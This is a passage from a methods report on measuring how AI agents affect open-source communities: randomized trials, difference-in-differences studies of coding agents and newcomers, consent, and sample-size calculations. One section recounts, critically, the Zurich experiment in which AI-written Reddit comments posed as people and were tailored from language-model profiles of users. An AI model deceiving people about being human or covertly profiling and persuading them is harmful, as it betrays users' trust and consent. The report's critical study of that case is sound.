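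An evaluator with enough projects could do the same with newcomers. Suppose 20 percent of newcomers return in projects without an agent. In projects where the agent answers a random half of newcomers, 15 percent of those it answers return, compared with 17 percent of the rest. Comparing the two groups within those projects shows that the return rate is 2 percentage points lower for newcomers the agent answered. Compared with the rate in projects without an agent, it is 5 points lower for those newcomers and 3 points lower for the rest.

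The main analysis of the ICLR trial didn't use the three groups to look for spillover. It compared the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback with the 22,364 others:

| Outcome | Not selected | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in a review's length after submission | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies | 110 words | 116 words |

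Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of those not selected. Reviews revised after feedback grew by about 80 words, but these reviewers, like the Teahouse's visitors, chose to take part. The fair estimate of the effect on length is 14 words, the difference between the full selected and unselected groups. The selected group includes the 7.9 percent of reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the agent judged that they didn't need any.

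Two researchers who didn't know which reviews had been revised preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time in a set of 100, but the set included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the advice. The trial also sent the comparison group no message at all, so some reviewers may have revised because a notification prompted them to look at their review again. Sending the comparison group a generic reminder would have separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the notification.

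Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer exchanges as a sign of engagement. Longer exchanges may also have meant extra work for authors and reviewers. The main results don't include the hours people spent or whether reviewers volunteered again. The share of papers accepted didn't change significantly.

### Whole projects, periods and start dates

Randomly choosing which projects get the agent keeps the two groups separate, as long as few people work in both, but finding enough projects is difficult. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* avoided this problem by creating six new Reddit communities and randomly assigning recruits to them. Two communities paid members to take part, two had moderation that emphasized civility, and two had neither.

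Six communities is still a very small sample. If an intervention had no effect, both treated communities would still score higher than both comparison communities one time in six by chance, however many people belonged to each. New communities also have no tired maintainers or established habits for an agent to disturb, so an evaluator would learn more from existing projects.

A single project can instead switch its agent on and off, with the periods in random order. This works for effects that fade quickly. In the review-load example, ten agent pull requests a week add 1.7 hours to the weekly backlog. After four weeks with the agent, reviewers have almost 7 hours of old work, which takes them two weeks to clear. Those two weeks would count as "off" even though the agent's earlier pull requests were still causing delays, so the evaluator should leave a gap between periods and exclude it from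 the comparison.

No gap between periods is long enough to remove the agent's effect on retention. Someone the agent discourages in March may be absent in April, when the agent is off, and in every month after that. The evaluator can group newcomers by the period in which they arrived and track them from then on, but those who arrive while the agent is off will encounter it as soon as it returns.

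When every project will eventually get the agent, the organization can randomly assign the start dates and compare projects that have the agent with those that don't yet. This comparison is no longer possible once the last project starts, so measuring slow effects requires long intervals between start dates. Projects that already have the agent are a poor substitute. Suppose the agent makes waiting times grow by a day each month for as long as it is there. A project that has just received it would then show the same monthly growth as one that received it last year, and comparing them would give an estimated effect of zero.

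### When projects have already chosen

Often the projects have adopted an agent before anyone thinks of measuring it. The evaluator can then use difference-in-differences, as the study of Copilot Reviewer did:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If the share of newcomers who return falls from 25 to 18 percent in projects with the agent, and from 24 to 21 percent in the others, the estimated effect is −7 − (−3), or −4 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must have followed similar trends before the agent was introduced. To check this, the evaluator should plot at least a year of earlier data for both. Similar trends still don't rule out that adopters expected a surge of work, which was the main doubt about the Copilot study.

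The method is more convincing when someone other than the participants makes the change. *Helpful or Harmful?* studied a deal-sharing site that began telling members when a post came from a newcomer and asking them to be lenient. Members wrote 46 percent more responses per day in a deal's first two days, with 10 percent fewer negative words. In a later version of the analysis, newcomers covered by the reminder were also 10 percent more likely to post another deal. An agent could give established members the same reminder without speaking to the newcomer.

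### Before and after: code review bots

The weakest design is the easiest to use because it needs only one group's records. Its best-known use in this field was to study bots that comment on each pull request with how much of the code the project's automatic tests cover. These bots follow fixed rules and predate AI agents.

Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, in *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, first examined 1,466 projects. Their extended analysis covers 1,194, with a year of data on each side of a bot's first comment. They left out the 30 days around that comment, when people were still getting used to the bot, and fitted this model to each monthly measure:

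y = α + β × time + γ × after + δ × months since adoption + controls

Here β is the trend before the bot arrives, γ is the jump when it arrives, and δ is the change in the trend afterward. The variable "after" is 0 before adoption and 1 afterward. Suppose a project merges one more pull request each month than the month before. When the bot arrives, monthly merges jump by 5, and afterward they grow by 1.5 a month instead of 1. Six months later, the bot's estimated effect is 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 extra merges a month. The published models use logarithms for many measures, but the reasoning is the same.

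After adoption, the number of merged pull requests jumped and then grew faster than before, while the number of unmerged ones declined faster. People's comments on merged pull requests rose slightly at first, then fell month by month. Comments on unmerged pull requests showed no lasting change, but maintainers became quicker to reject those pull requests. Merging took longer just after adoption, with no further trend.

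The researchers interviewed 12 developers to find out why. Several said the bot notified contributors about missing tests, so maintainers no longer had to. One worried that maintainers had come to trust bots too much and therefore talked less. Eight said they had seen less communication in their own projects. But the researchers had presented the findings to them before asking for explanations, so the interviews are better evidence of possible reasons than of whether the changes occurred.

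*What to Expect from Code Review Bots on GitHub?* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2020) reports a related survey, to which 127 of 1,960 invited maintainers responded. The most common change they reported was less manual work, which 33 mentioned. But 36 percent thought comments had increased, whereas the records showed a decline. They may have been counting the bot's comments, which the analysis of records excluded.

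Only four respondents described unexpected harm, such as distracting messages, extra time spent on tests, and newcomers dropping out. The evidence that newcomers dropped out is particularly weak, because it comes from two maintainers and nobody surveyed the newcomers. One maintainer had seen newcomers close their pull requests after a bot commented, and the other thought a message about lower test coverage could daunt someone who expected thanks. Their remarks justify checking whether newcomers leave after a bot's comment, but they don't show how often it happens.

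A test-coverage bot is useful only to a project with automatic tests, so its arrival may coincide with a campaign to write more tests, a new contributor guide or an energetic new maintainer. Any of these could lead to more merges. The researchers excluded projects that used several of the studied bots or certain other kinds of bot, which removes some alternative explanations. They call their method regression discontinuity, but that name usually refers to comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff they can't control, whereas these projects chose when to adopt a bot.

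Two choices in the analysis also limit what it can show about a community. The models hold constant the number of pull requests that people opened each month, so they would not measure the harm if a bot discouraged people from opening any. Between the first and the extended analysis, the researchers also dropped 272 projects in which the bot had made no comments for the last four months. This keeps inactive bots from distorting the results, but it probably removes many projects that tried the bot and disliked it.

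An evaluator who has only before-and-after data can still test whether the agent caused a jump. They can rerun the analysis with a false start date six months before the real one, which should show no jump. They can also look at something the agent couldn't have changed, such as traffic to a part of the project it can't access. If either check shows the same jump, the agent is probably not the cause.

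### Two experiments that communities rejected

In the stronger designs, someone else decides whether a person encounters the agent. People may object to that however good the statistics are, and two experiments show what happens when researchers don't ask for consent.

The first took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments there between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). There were 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The researchers used another language model to guess each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the arguments could be tailored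 to them.

The moderators learned of the experiment only afterward. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and said they would have refused permission. They objected to the false identities and the profiling, and complained that the researchers had switched from the arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," they wrote. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, similarly asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

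The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended their work. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and the insights important, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. A university spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the commission intended to coordinate with communities before future experiments.

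The second case involved no AI. According to a report by Linux's Technical Advisory Board, quoted in Machek (2021), researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities in August 2020 to send patches to developers of Linux, the open-source operating system. The researchers were studying whether flawed code could get past reviewers, in a project they called "hypocrite commits". Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* gives the total as five patches from two fake accounts.

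Five patches add little to Linux's review load, but the resulting loss of trust meant the board had to re-examine 435 contributions associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 70 hours. The researchers published an open letter of apology. The University of Minnesota also apologized for the "extra work" and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The board proposed that the university review its patches internally before sending them, and planned to work with researchers on a guide to good practice, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

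Secrecy also damages measurement. Once members learn that some accounts were fake, they may treat newcomers with suspicion for months, and that suspicion will affect the results of any later study of the community.

### Trials that a community agrees to

The r/science and ICLR trials also used random assignment, and both had the cooperation of the people in charge. The moderators of r/science suggested the experiment, and both they and MIT's ethics board reviewed it. Matias reported back to the community. At ICLR, reviewers knew that a language model had written the feedback, and they could ignore it. An ethics board classified the trial as low risk.

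Moderators and organizers can't consent for everyone, and newcomers have no say in a vote held before they arrive. A project that tests an agent should therefore seek the community's approval and also let individuals opt out. A public notice can name the agent's account and the person responsible for it, state what the agent may do and for how long, list the measures, and explain how to avoid the agent. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40 percent of users valued transparency most in social-media experiments, more than chose any other factor.

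Letting newcomers opt out complicates the comparison. If 30 of 100 newcomers assigned to the agent ask for a person instead, the other 70 are probably more comfortable with AI than average. Comparing only those 70 with the whole comparison group would make the agent look better than it is. The solution, used at ICLR, is to count all 100 in the group they were assigned to. The comparison then measures the effect on newcomers of offering this agent and letting people decline it, which is the choice the community faces. The number who decline is also worth reporting.

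The trial also needs stopping rules that the community has agreed to in advance. The maintainers might halt it if the agent attacks someone, if waits pass a fixed limit, or if enough members ask. Stopping early because of good results is riskier, since chance produces some encouraging weeks in almost any trial. An evaluator who checks every Friday and stops at the first good result will often declare success for an agent that has no effect. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that field tests of AI can begin small and controlled and expand gradually, as drug trials do. For a project, that could mean starting with members who volunteer to work with the agent.

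### What disclosure does to the measurement

The Zurich researchers were right that disclosure changes what an experiment measures. People may distrust a labeled agent's advice, ignore it or read it more critically, so the result combines the effects of the agent's work and its label. A community deciding whether to admit a labeled agent needs to know this combined effect. The effect of an agent passing as a person would matter only if the project planned to hide that it was an agent.

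Knowing about the trial can also change how people behave. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* notes that members of the six experimental Reddit communities knew researchers were watching. People who know this may be more polite than usual. If both groups know, much of this effect cancels out in the comparison, although a project's tone may still get worse once the trial ends. Reviewers who dislike the agent could judge its work more harshly or give the comparison group extra help.

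Evaluators can limit these distortions without deceiving anyone. They can announce the trial and label every message from the agent without publishing which newcomers or issues are in the comparison group. They can hide names, labels and dates from the people who rate tone or good faith. Similarly, the moderators of r/science, who had approved every part of the experiment, hid the rule messages from themselves.

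## What studies of AI coding agents and newcomers have found

In the summer of 2026, two research teams used difference-in-differences to study how adopting a coding agent affects newcomers to open-source projects. One team reported that newcomers' share of participation fell as soon as a project adopted an agent. The other team, reporting eight days later, found no significant fall in the number of newcomers. People arguing for and against an agent could each cite one of these studies, although the first measured newcomers' share of participation and the second measured their number.

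### Two results that seem to conflict

Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, studied 11,097 GitHub projects from January 2023 to May 2026. They used the Sun and Abraham estimator, a version of difference-in-differences that accounts for projects adopting agents at different times by keeping those that already have one out of the comparison group. Adopting an agent did not significantly change the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points and stayed lower. A measure of "review depth" rose by 5.3 percent, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as work moving from writing code to reviewing it.

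In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found 1,888 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for an agent such as Cursor or Claude Code. In their main analysis, they compared the 603 that had a genuine period before adoption with similar projects that had not adopted an agent. The estimated effect on newcomer arrivals ranged from a small increase to a slight decrease, depending on the statistical method, and no method showed a significant decline. Onboarding and retention did not change.

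| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 11,097 in total | 603 adopters in the main analysis, plus matched controls |
| Sign of adoption | Not given in the abstract | First commit of a configuration file |
| Choice of controls | Not given in the abstract | Matched non-adopters, with no matching method given in the abstract |
| Newcomer measure | Share of participation | Number arriving, onboarding and retention |
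| Result | Down 3.7 percentage points | No significant decline |

Neither abstract defines a newcomer, and Xu and colleagues' abstract doesn't state how soon people had to return to count as retained. It also gives no confidence interval for newcomer arrivals, so it is unclear how large a decline the study can rule out.

### How a share can fall when nobody leaves

Suppose 20 of a project's 100 participants are newcomers. If 23 agents join and everyone stays, the newcomers' share falls by 3.7 percentage points, to 16.3 percent (20 of 123), even though their number hasn't changed. The two studies could therefore both be right. Zhang and colleagues favor this explanation, writing that agents are diluting human participation, not displacing people.

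The explanation works only if agents count as participants, which the abstract doesn't establish. Also, few projects would have 23 separate agent accounts. If the share is of pull requests instead, one agent could produce the same drop by adding 23 pull requests to 100. But the typical project that Raida and Hou studied in mid-2025 had only one or two agent-written pull requests in three months, so most of the average drop would have to come from a minority of heavy users.

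Another of Zhang and colleagues' results raises doubt. They report that "human contributor density" fell by 0.019, which they interpret as people making up a smaller share of participation. If density is people's share of all participants, it fell by 1.9 percentage points. Newcomers are some of those people, so if only the number of agents changed, the newcomers' share could have fallen by at most 1.9 points. In the example, adding 23 agents reduces the human share from 100 to 81 percent, a much larger drop than the study found.

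The p-value for density implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 3.1 points, and the 3.7-point estimate is uncertain too. The two measures may also have different denominators, in which case the results don't conflict. If the denominators are the same, dilution probably explains only part of the drop.

The rest could come from a change in the mix of human contributors. If newcomers fall from 20 to 16 while established contributors rise from 80 to 84, the project still has 100 human contributors, but the newcomers' share has dropped by 4 points. An unchanged number of contributors therefore doesn't show that newcomers are still arriving at the old rate. Xu and colleagues' result is better evidence on that question because they counted newcomers directly. Settling it for the projects in Zhang and colleagues' study would require separate monthly counts of human newcomers, other human contributors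 and agents.

### Different signs of adoption find different projects

The studies may also disagree because they examined different adopters. A configuration file often guides a tool that contributors run on their own computers, so newcomers may never encounter the tool, whereas an agent's pull request is public and somebody has to answer it.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dated a project's adoption of agents from its first agent-written pull request. It identified such pull requests from branch names, account names and credits left by the tools. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) later re-examined 509 of the 518 adopting projects and found that 236 (46 percent) had no AI configuration files in their shared code. A study that identified adopters by searching for configuration files would miss those projects and might use some of them as controls.

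Other detection methods also differ widely in which projects they find. Khosravani and Mockus found that a census based on pull requests misses 79 percent of the projects whose commits show Claude Code use, while a census based on commits misses essentially all projects that use Codex. Agents found through pull requests mostly build features, while those found through commits mostly do maintenance. An agent that does small maintenance jobs may be more likely to take tasks that a beginner would have chosen.

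Detection errors also make effects look smaller. Suppose adopting an agent causes a project to lose five newcomers a year, but only 80 percent of the projects classed as adopters use one, and so do 20 percent of those classed as controls. Actual use then differs by 60 percentage points between the groups, so the estimated loss would be only three newcomers a year. Both kinds of error are likely, because configuration files can sit unused and, as Robbes and colleagues concluded from their study of new projects, a significant amount of agent activity goes undetected.

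Many projects have no period before adoption to study. Xu and colleagues' main analysis excludes 1,285 of its 1,888 adopting projects (68 percent) for this reason. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the beginning or after years of development. The finding that newcomers keep arriving therefore applies to established projects. If a project has always used an agent, the agent may have kept newcomers away from the start, and a before-and-after comparison cannot detect that.

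### Agents and more complex code

Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents make code harder to understand, which might deter newcomers. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a program can take through a piece of code, rose by 3 to 4 percent per function across all languages after projects adopted an agent. Cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by about 11 percent per function in Python projects, roughly a quarter of an earlier estimate.

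Newcomer participation did not fall in the groups of projects where complexity rose. This is evidence against a strong, immediate effect, but the harm might take longer to appear. Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude configuration files in their December 2024 data, so projects that adopted Claude Code had at most about a year and a half of records after adoption.

Agarwal and colleagues found a much larger rise in cognitive complexity. They divided adopters into 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor and 117 that had used one before their first agent pull request:

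| Estimated change after adopting an agent | No AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | Up 36% | Up 3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | Up 77% | Down 6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | Up 18% | Up 19%, not significant |
| Cognitive complexity | Up 35% | Up 43% |

Agarwal and colleagues' result may differ from Xu and colleagues' partly because the two teams measured complexity differently. Agarwal and colleagues report it for the whole project, whereas Xu and colleagues report it per function. A project with 100 functions that gains 39 similar ones has 39 percent more complexity in total but no more per function. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, which should remove some of this effect. The adopting projects in their study also used agents more than most, because each needed at least ten agent pull requests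 to be included.

That entry rule excludes a project that tried an agent, disliked it and stopped after three pull requests. The estimates therefore describe projects that kept going, which may be the ones where the agent caused the least trouble.

Agarwal and colleagues chose controls from GitHub projects with at least ten stars. They fitted a model that predicted adoption from each project's age and its activity over the previous six months, then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had similar predictions and the same main programming language. The model scored the adopter higher in 92 to 99 percent of pairs of one adopter and one non-adopter, which suggests that similar projects without an agent were hard to find. The 117 projects that had already used an AI editor had only 73 controls between them.

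In that group, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that early difference unless it was in use before there was any record of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge isolated differences before adoption as a concern, though they found no sustained trend. An earlier study of the Cursor editor, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), also found a brief gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity, which makes it more likely that at least some of the increase is real.

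Agarwal and colleagues did not measure what happens to newcomers. Their model also holds the number of contributors constant, so it could miss a slowdown caused by people leaving.

### Slightly more contributors in small, young projects

In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a sign of broader participation. They tracked AI use through developers' saved conversations with coding assistants, a less common source of evidence. Some developers save these conversations in their project's files with a tool called SpecStory. The researchers collected 13,360 conversations from 1,356 projects and dated each project's adoption of AI from its earliest saved conversation.

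Removing trivial and inaccessible projects left 1,240. In 632 of these, the first conversation took place before or at the moment the project appeared on GitHub, so the main before-and-after comparison covers the other 608. The average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7 after adoption, while the median stayed at one.

This increase is weak evidence of AI's effect, because the study has no control group and about 90 percent of the original sample dated from 2025 or later. A young project with one developer often gains a second whether or not anyone uses an assistant. The same projects' average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7, perhaps because their initial burst of work had ended. Both changes could result from the projects getting older.

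Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 114 larger and more mature projects, which averaged 5 contributors and 3.5 years of age. Participation did not broaden in these projects, where the share of contributors who were active fell from 88 to 74 percent. In the main group, it had risen from 79 to 87 percent. They conclude that the main group's result may reflect which projects were in it, and they describe their findings as associations, not effects.

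In an accompanying survey, 20 of the 25 developers who responded agreed that AI made them more comfortable making a first open-source contribution. All of the respondents came from projects where somebody already used an assistant, and only 4.2 percent of those invited answered. Their answers suggest one way AI could bring people in, but the project records don't show that it did. The number of people who commented on or reviewed work in each project stayed low, so a newcomer could have contributed code without getting to know anyone. Maintainers had already raised this possibility at EuroPython.

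### Changes that reach every community

Comparisons between adopters and non-adopters cannot detect a change that affects both equally. Suppose two similar projects each gain ten newcomers a month. One adopts an agent, and around the same time people everywhere start asking chatbots the questions they used to ask in public forums. Both projects drop to seven newcomers a month. The difference-in-differences estimate is zero, although each project gains 30 percent fewer newcomers than before.

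In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent relative to comparison sites, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found. Their study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 and summarized in stdlib's *What We're No Longer Seeing*, compared the English-language site with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less helpful at the time. Both experienced and inexperienced Stack Overflow users posted less.

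The researchers call this figure a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites may also have turned to ChatGPT. That would have reduced activity there too, so the measured gap would understate the effect. The study was possible because some communities had much less exposure to ChatGPT than others. A comparison group like that would be hard to find in 2026, when people can use AI to contribute to almost any project.

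More recent evidence comes from Grafana, which makes open-source software for monitoring computer systems. David Allen, who leads its work with developers, presented its figures at the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2026. According to stdlib, Allen had come to expect the community to grow by 8 to 18 percent a quarter. Then one quarter the number of people entering it fell by 27 percent, while use of the software continued to rise. Visits to community sites from unpaid search results and similar sources were down about 30 percent, which Grafana traced to people asking language models instead. We can't tell from one company's figures how widespread this is, but they show that a project may gain users while fewer people enter its community.

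AI use is also spreading among contributors to projects that have never formally adopted an agent. In *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt found that the share of commits with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from people who declared that an AI tool had helped them. The share from autonomous agents' accounts ended the year close to where it began. A project without its own agent may therefore receive much the same AI-assisted work as one with an agent.

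An effect that all communities share doesn't bias an estimate of what one agent does. If newcomers would have stopped asking questions anyway, refusing the agent permission won't bring them back. But a finding that adopters did no worse than others is not evidence that AI has left communities unharmed, because both groups may have declined. To look for a shared decline, an evaluator can compare the number of newcomers with the number of users, as Grafana did, and ask recent users where they went for help and whether they knew the project had a community.

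Newcomers who move between projects can also bias the estimate. Suppose two similar projects each attract ten newcomers a month. One adopts an agent that discourages two of its newcomers, and both join the other project, which is in the comparison group. The adopter now has eight newcomers and the other project has twelve, so the estimated effect is −4, twice the adopter's actual loss, although open source as a whole has lost nobody. A maintainer would still care about the two who left, while someone responsible for many projects might care more about the total.

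### Applying the averages to one agent

Xu and colleagues' study supports the claim that adopting a coding agent doesn't usually lead to a large and rapid loss of newcomers in an established project. A maintainer therefore has little evidence for refusing an agent on the grounds that agents always crowd people out. Zhang and colleagues' study supports a narrower warning that newcomers may make up a smaller share of the project's activity, but its abstract doesn't establish whether fewer newcomers arrive. Maintainers can also reasonably expect somewhat more complex code, although estimates of the increase vary widely.

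These claims concern the adoption of coding agents in general, not the effects of giving an agent a specific permission. None of the four studies compares projects that let an agent answer newcomers with projects that don't, or an agent that may close issues with one that may only propose code. A project can count as an adopter because one contributor set up an assistant in an editor, and such a project provides little evidence about an agent that rejects beginners' pull requests without a person's approval.

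An average effect of zero can also hide large effects in both directions. If half of the adopters gain two newcomers a month and the other half lose two, the average is zero, and a maintainer would need to know which half their project resembles. Zhang and colleagues found that effects varied with a project's size, programming language and maturity. Even a project that matches the typical adopter in those respects may differ in unrecorded ways, such as whether its maintainers wanted the agent or have time to supervise it.

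The averages therefore can't show that a particular agent is safe for newcomers, or that it caused a decline in one project. If an established project's monthly newcomers fall from 20 to 10 after its agent gains a permission, that drop would be unusual among adopters, based on Xu and colleagues' result, but the agent could still have caused it. The project needs its own comparison to find out.

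## How many newcomers and how many months a trial needs

A project's own comparison can show whether an agent affects retention only if it includes enough newcomers. Suppose a project gets 120 newcomers a year, of whom 20 percent normally return. If it assigns them at random for a year, 60 deal with the agent and 60 don't. If the agent cut retention to 15 percent, the project would expect nine people in the agent's group to return instead of 12, a difference that chance often produces. A trial of this size has only about an 11 percent chance of detecting the fall.

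A significant result would also be misleading, because the groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to reach significance. If the true fall were five points, a significant result would exaggerate it nearly threefold. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that small studies generally inflate the effects they find.

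### Detecting a fall and ruling one out

To calculate how many newcomers a trial needs, the evaluator chooses three things: the smallest difference that matters, the significance level (the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually 5 percent) and the power (the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, usually 80 percent). The simplest formula is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

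Here n is the number of newcomers in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to return without and with the agent. The usual significance level makes z₁ equal to 1.96, and the usual power makes z₂ equal to 0.84. In words, the trial must grow with the random variation in the two groups, and it must quadruple each time the difference halves. For a fall from 20 to 15 percent:

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 903

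*artbin* (Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly fuller formula for a standard test, which yields 906. Detecting a two-point fall, from 20 to 18 percent, would take more than 6,000 newcomers per group.

Failing to detect a fall doesn't show that retention held up. If 20 percent returned in both groups of the one-year trial, the 95 percent interval would still run from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. An evaluator who wants to give an agent more autonomy has to show that any fall is smaller than the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that decision-makers have agreed in advance to tolerate. The formula becomes:

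n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − expected fall)²

With a five-point margin and no expected fall, each group needs 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,005 newcomers. The test is only for a worsening, at a one-sided level of 2.5 percent, so z₁ is still 1.96. The project with 120 newcomers a year would need nearly 17 years to recruit the 2,010 people for both groups.

### Wider margins and more frequent outcomes

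A wider margin shortens the trial quickly:

| Largest fall tolerated, from 20% | Newcomers per group | Years of recruitment at 120 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,570 | 26 |
| 5 points | 1,005 | 17 |
| 8 points | 393 | 6.6 |
| 10 points | 252 | 4.2 |

If 20% of newcomers normally stay, a project that tolerates a ten-point fall accepts losing half of those who would have stayed. Medical trials provide a rough comparison. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among trials that compared proportions, equivalent to a fifth of the comparison group's rate. A five-point margin here is a quarter of the 20% rate, so it is already looser than that median in relative terms.

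*Through the looking glass* explains that a trial needs considerably fewer participants if the evaluator assumes that the new option is slightly better. Assuming that the agent raises retention to 22 percent reduces the requirement from 1,005 to 532 newcomers per group. But if the agent makes no difference, a trial of that size has only about a 53 percent chance of showing that it is acceptable.

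Another way to save time is to measure something that happens more often. In 2020 the Wikimedia Foundation's Growth team, which builds features for newcomers, simulated experiments on groups of 4 to 16 Wikipedias. *Scale*, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker, reports the results. It counts a change as detectable if an experiment has a 90 percent chance of finding it, and it gives changes in relative terms, so a 10 percent rise takes a rate from 30 to 33 percent. With four wikis, the team could detect a 10 percent change in retention in two months and a 5 percent change in six. With 16 wikis, even six months was too short to detect a 2 percent change in retention, but six to eight weeks was enough to detect a 2 percent change in the share of newcomers who made a first edit.

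First edits are a poor substitute, however, since the Newcomer Homepage later raised them with no detectable effect on retention.

### Pooling projects

An organization that hosts many projects can recruit newcomers in all of them at once. If it draws lots for whole projects, it pays a penalty, because newcomers to the same project meet the same maintainers and habits. Their outcomes resemble one another, and each additional newcomer adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all the variation that lies between projects. The evaluator multiplies the required number by the design effect:

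design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 50 newcomers per project and a within-project correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the required number of newcomers almost doubles, from 1,005 to 1,990 per group. If average retention is 20 percent, even this small correlation means that about two-thirds of projects have retention rates between 14 and 26 percent.

Recruiting for longer in the same projects is a poor remedy:

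| Newcomers per project | Design effect | Newcomers per group | Projects per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1,186 | 119 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 1,990 | 40 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 5,005 | 26 |

At this correlation, a project always contributes less information than 50 unrelated newcomers would, however many people join it. A trial therefore needs at least 21 projects per group, however long it runs. The correlation may also be higher than 0.02. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values fall between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.05 the trial with 50 newcomers per project would need 70 projects per group instead of 40.

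The simple formula also assumes that all projects are the same size, which is rare in open source. Using the largest project's size for m gives a cautious figure. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* covers versions of the formula for uneven projects, staggered starts and trials that measure each project beforehand.

Randomly assigning newcomers within each project, as the Growth team's experiments did, avoids most of the penalty. But this design can miss harm that spills over to the comparison group, such as longer waits for review.

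A trial also needs more people when its groups are unequal in size. Warncke-Wang and colleagues gave the Newcomer Homepage to 80 percent of accounts because earlier experiments had looked promising. That split needs about 56 percent more people than an equal one to reach the same precision. Maintainers who want nearly everyone to have the agent during a trial can expect to wait longer for the result.

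### Whether the average applies to one project

A pooled trial estimates the agent's average effect, but a maintainer has to decide about one project. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests from five agents in code repositories with more than 100 stars during the first seven months of 2025. Differences between repositories accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in how long the pull requests took to be merged or closed (95 percent interval, 24 to 52 percent). This estimate adjusts for the change, the agent, and features of the repository such as its popularity, language and age.

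Waits for people's pull requests also varied between repositories, but less. In 280 repositories with enough pull requests of both kinds, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's, with an interval of 1.41 to 2.18. Among pull requests that wait several hours, those in a fairly slow repository (one standard deviation above the average) typically took about 2.8 times as long as usual if an agent wrote them and 2.2 times if a person did. The gap between agents' waits and people's must therefore vary between repositories.

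This is indirect evidence that a pooled average may not apply to a particular project. Russo measured elapsed time, not reviewers' effort or newcomers' retention, and excluded pull requests that were still open. Most of the repositories had only one kind of agent, so differences between agents may explain some of the differences between repositories. The size of pull requests, which the submitter settles before any review, showed a similar gap between agents and people, so part of the pattern may arise before maintainers respond.

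Russo's figures also suggest that frequent outcomes provide less information than their number implies. For people's pull requests in the matched repositories, the intraclass correlation of waiting time was 0.17. If an organization randomizes whole projects, 50 of those pull requests in one project provide only about as much information as five unrelated ones. Measuring each project's waiting times before the trial would recover some of the lost information.

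Multilevel models offer a compromise between relying on one project's few newcomers and ignoring them. They estimate each project's effect as a weighted average:

estimate = w × the project's own result + (1 − w) × the average result

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

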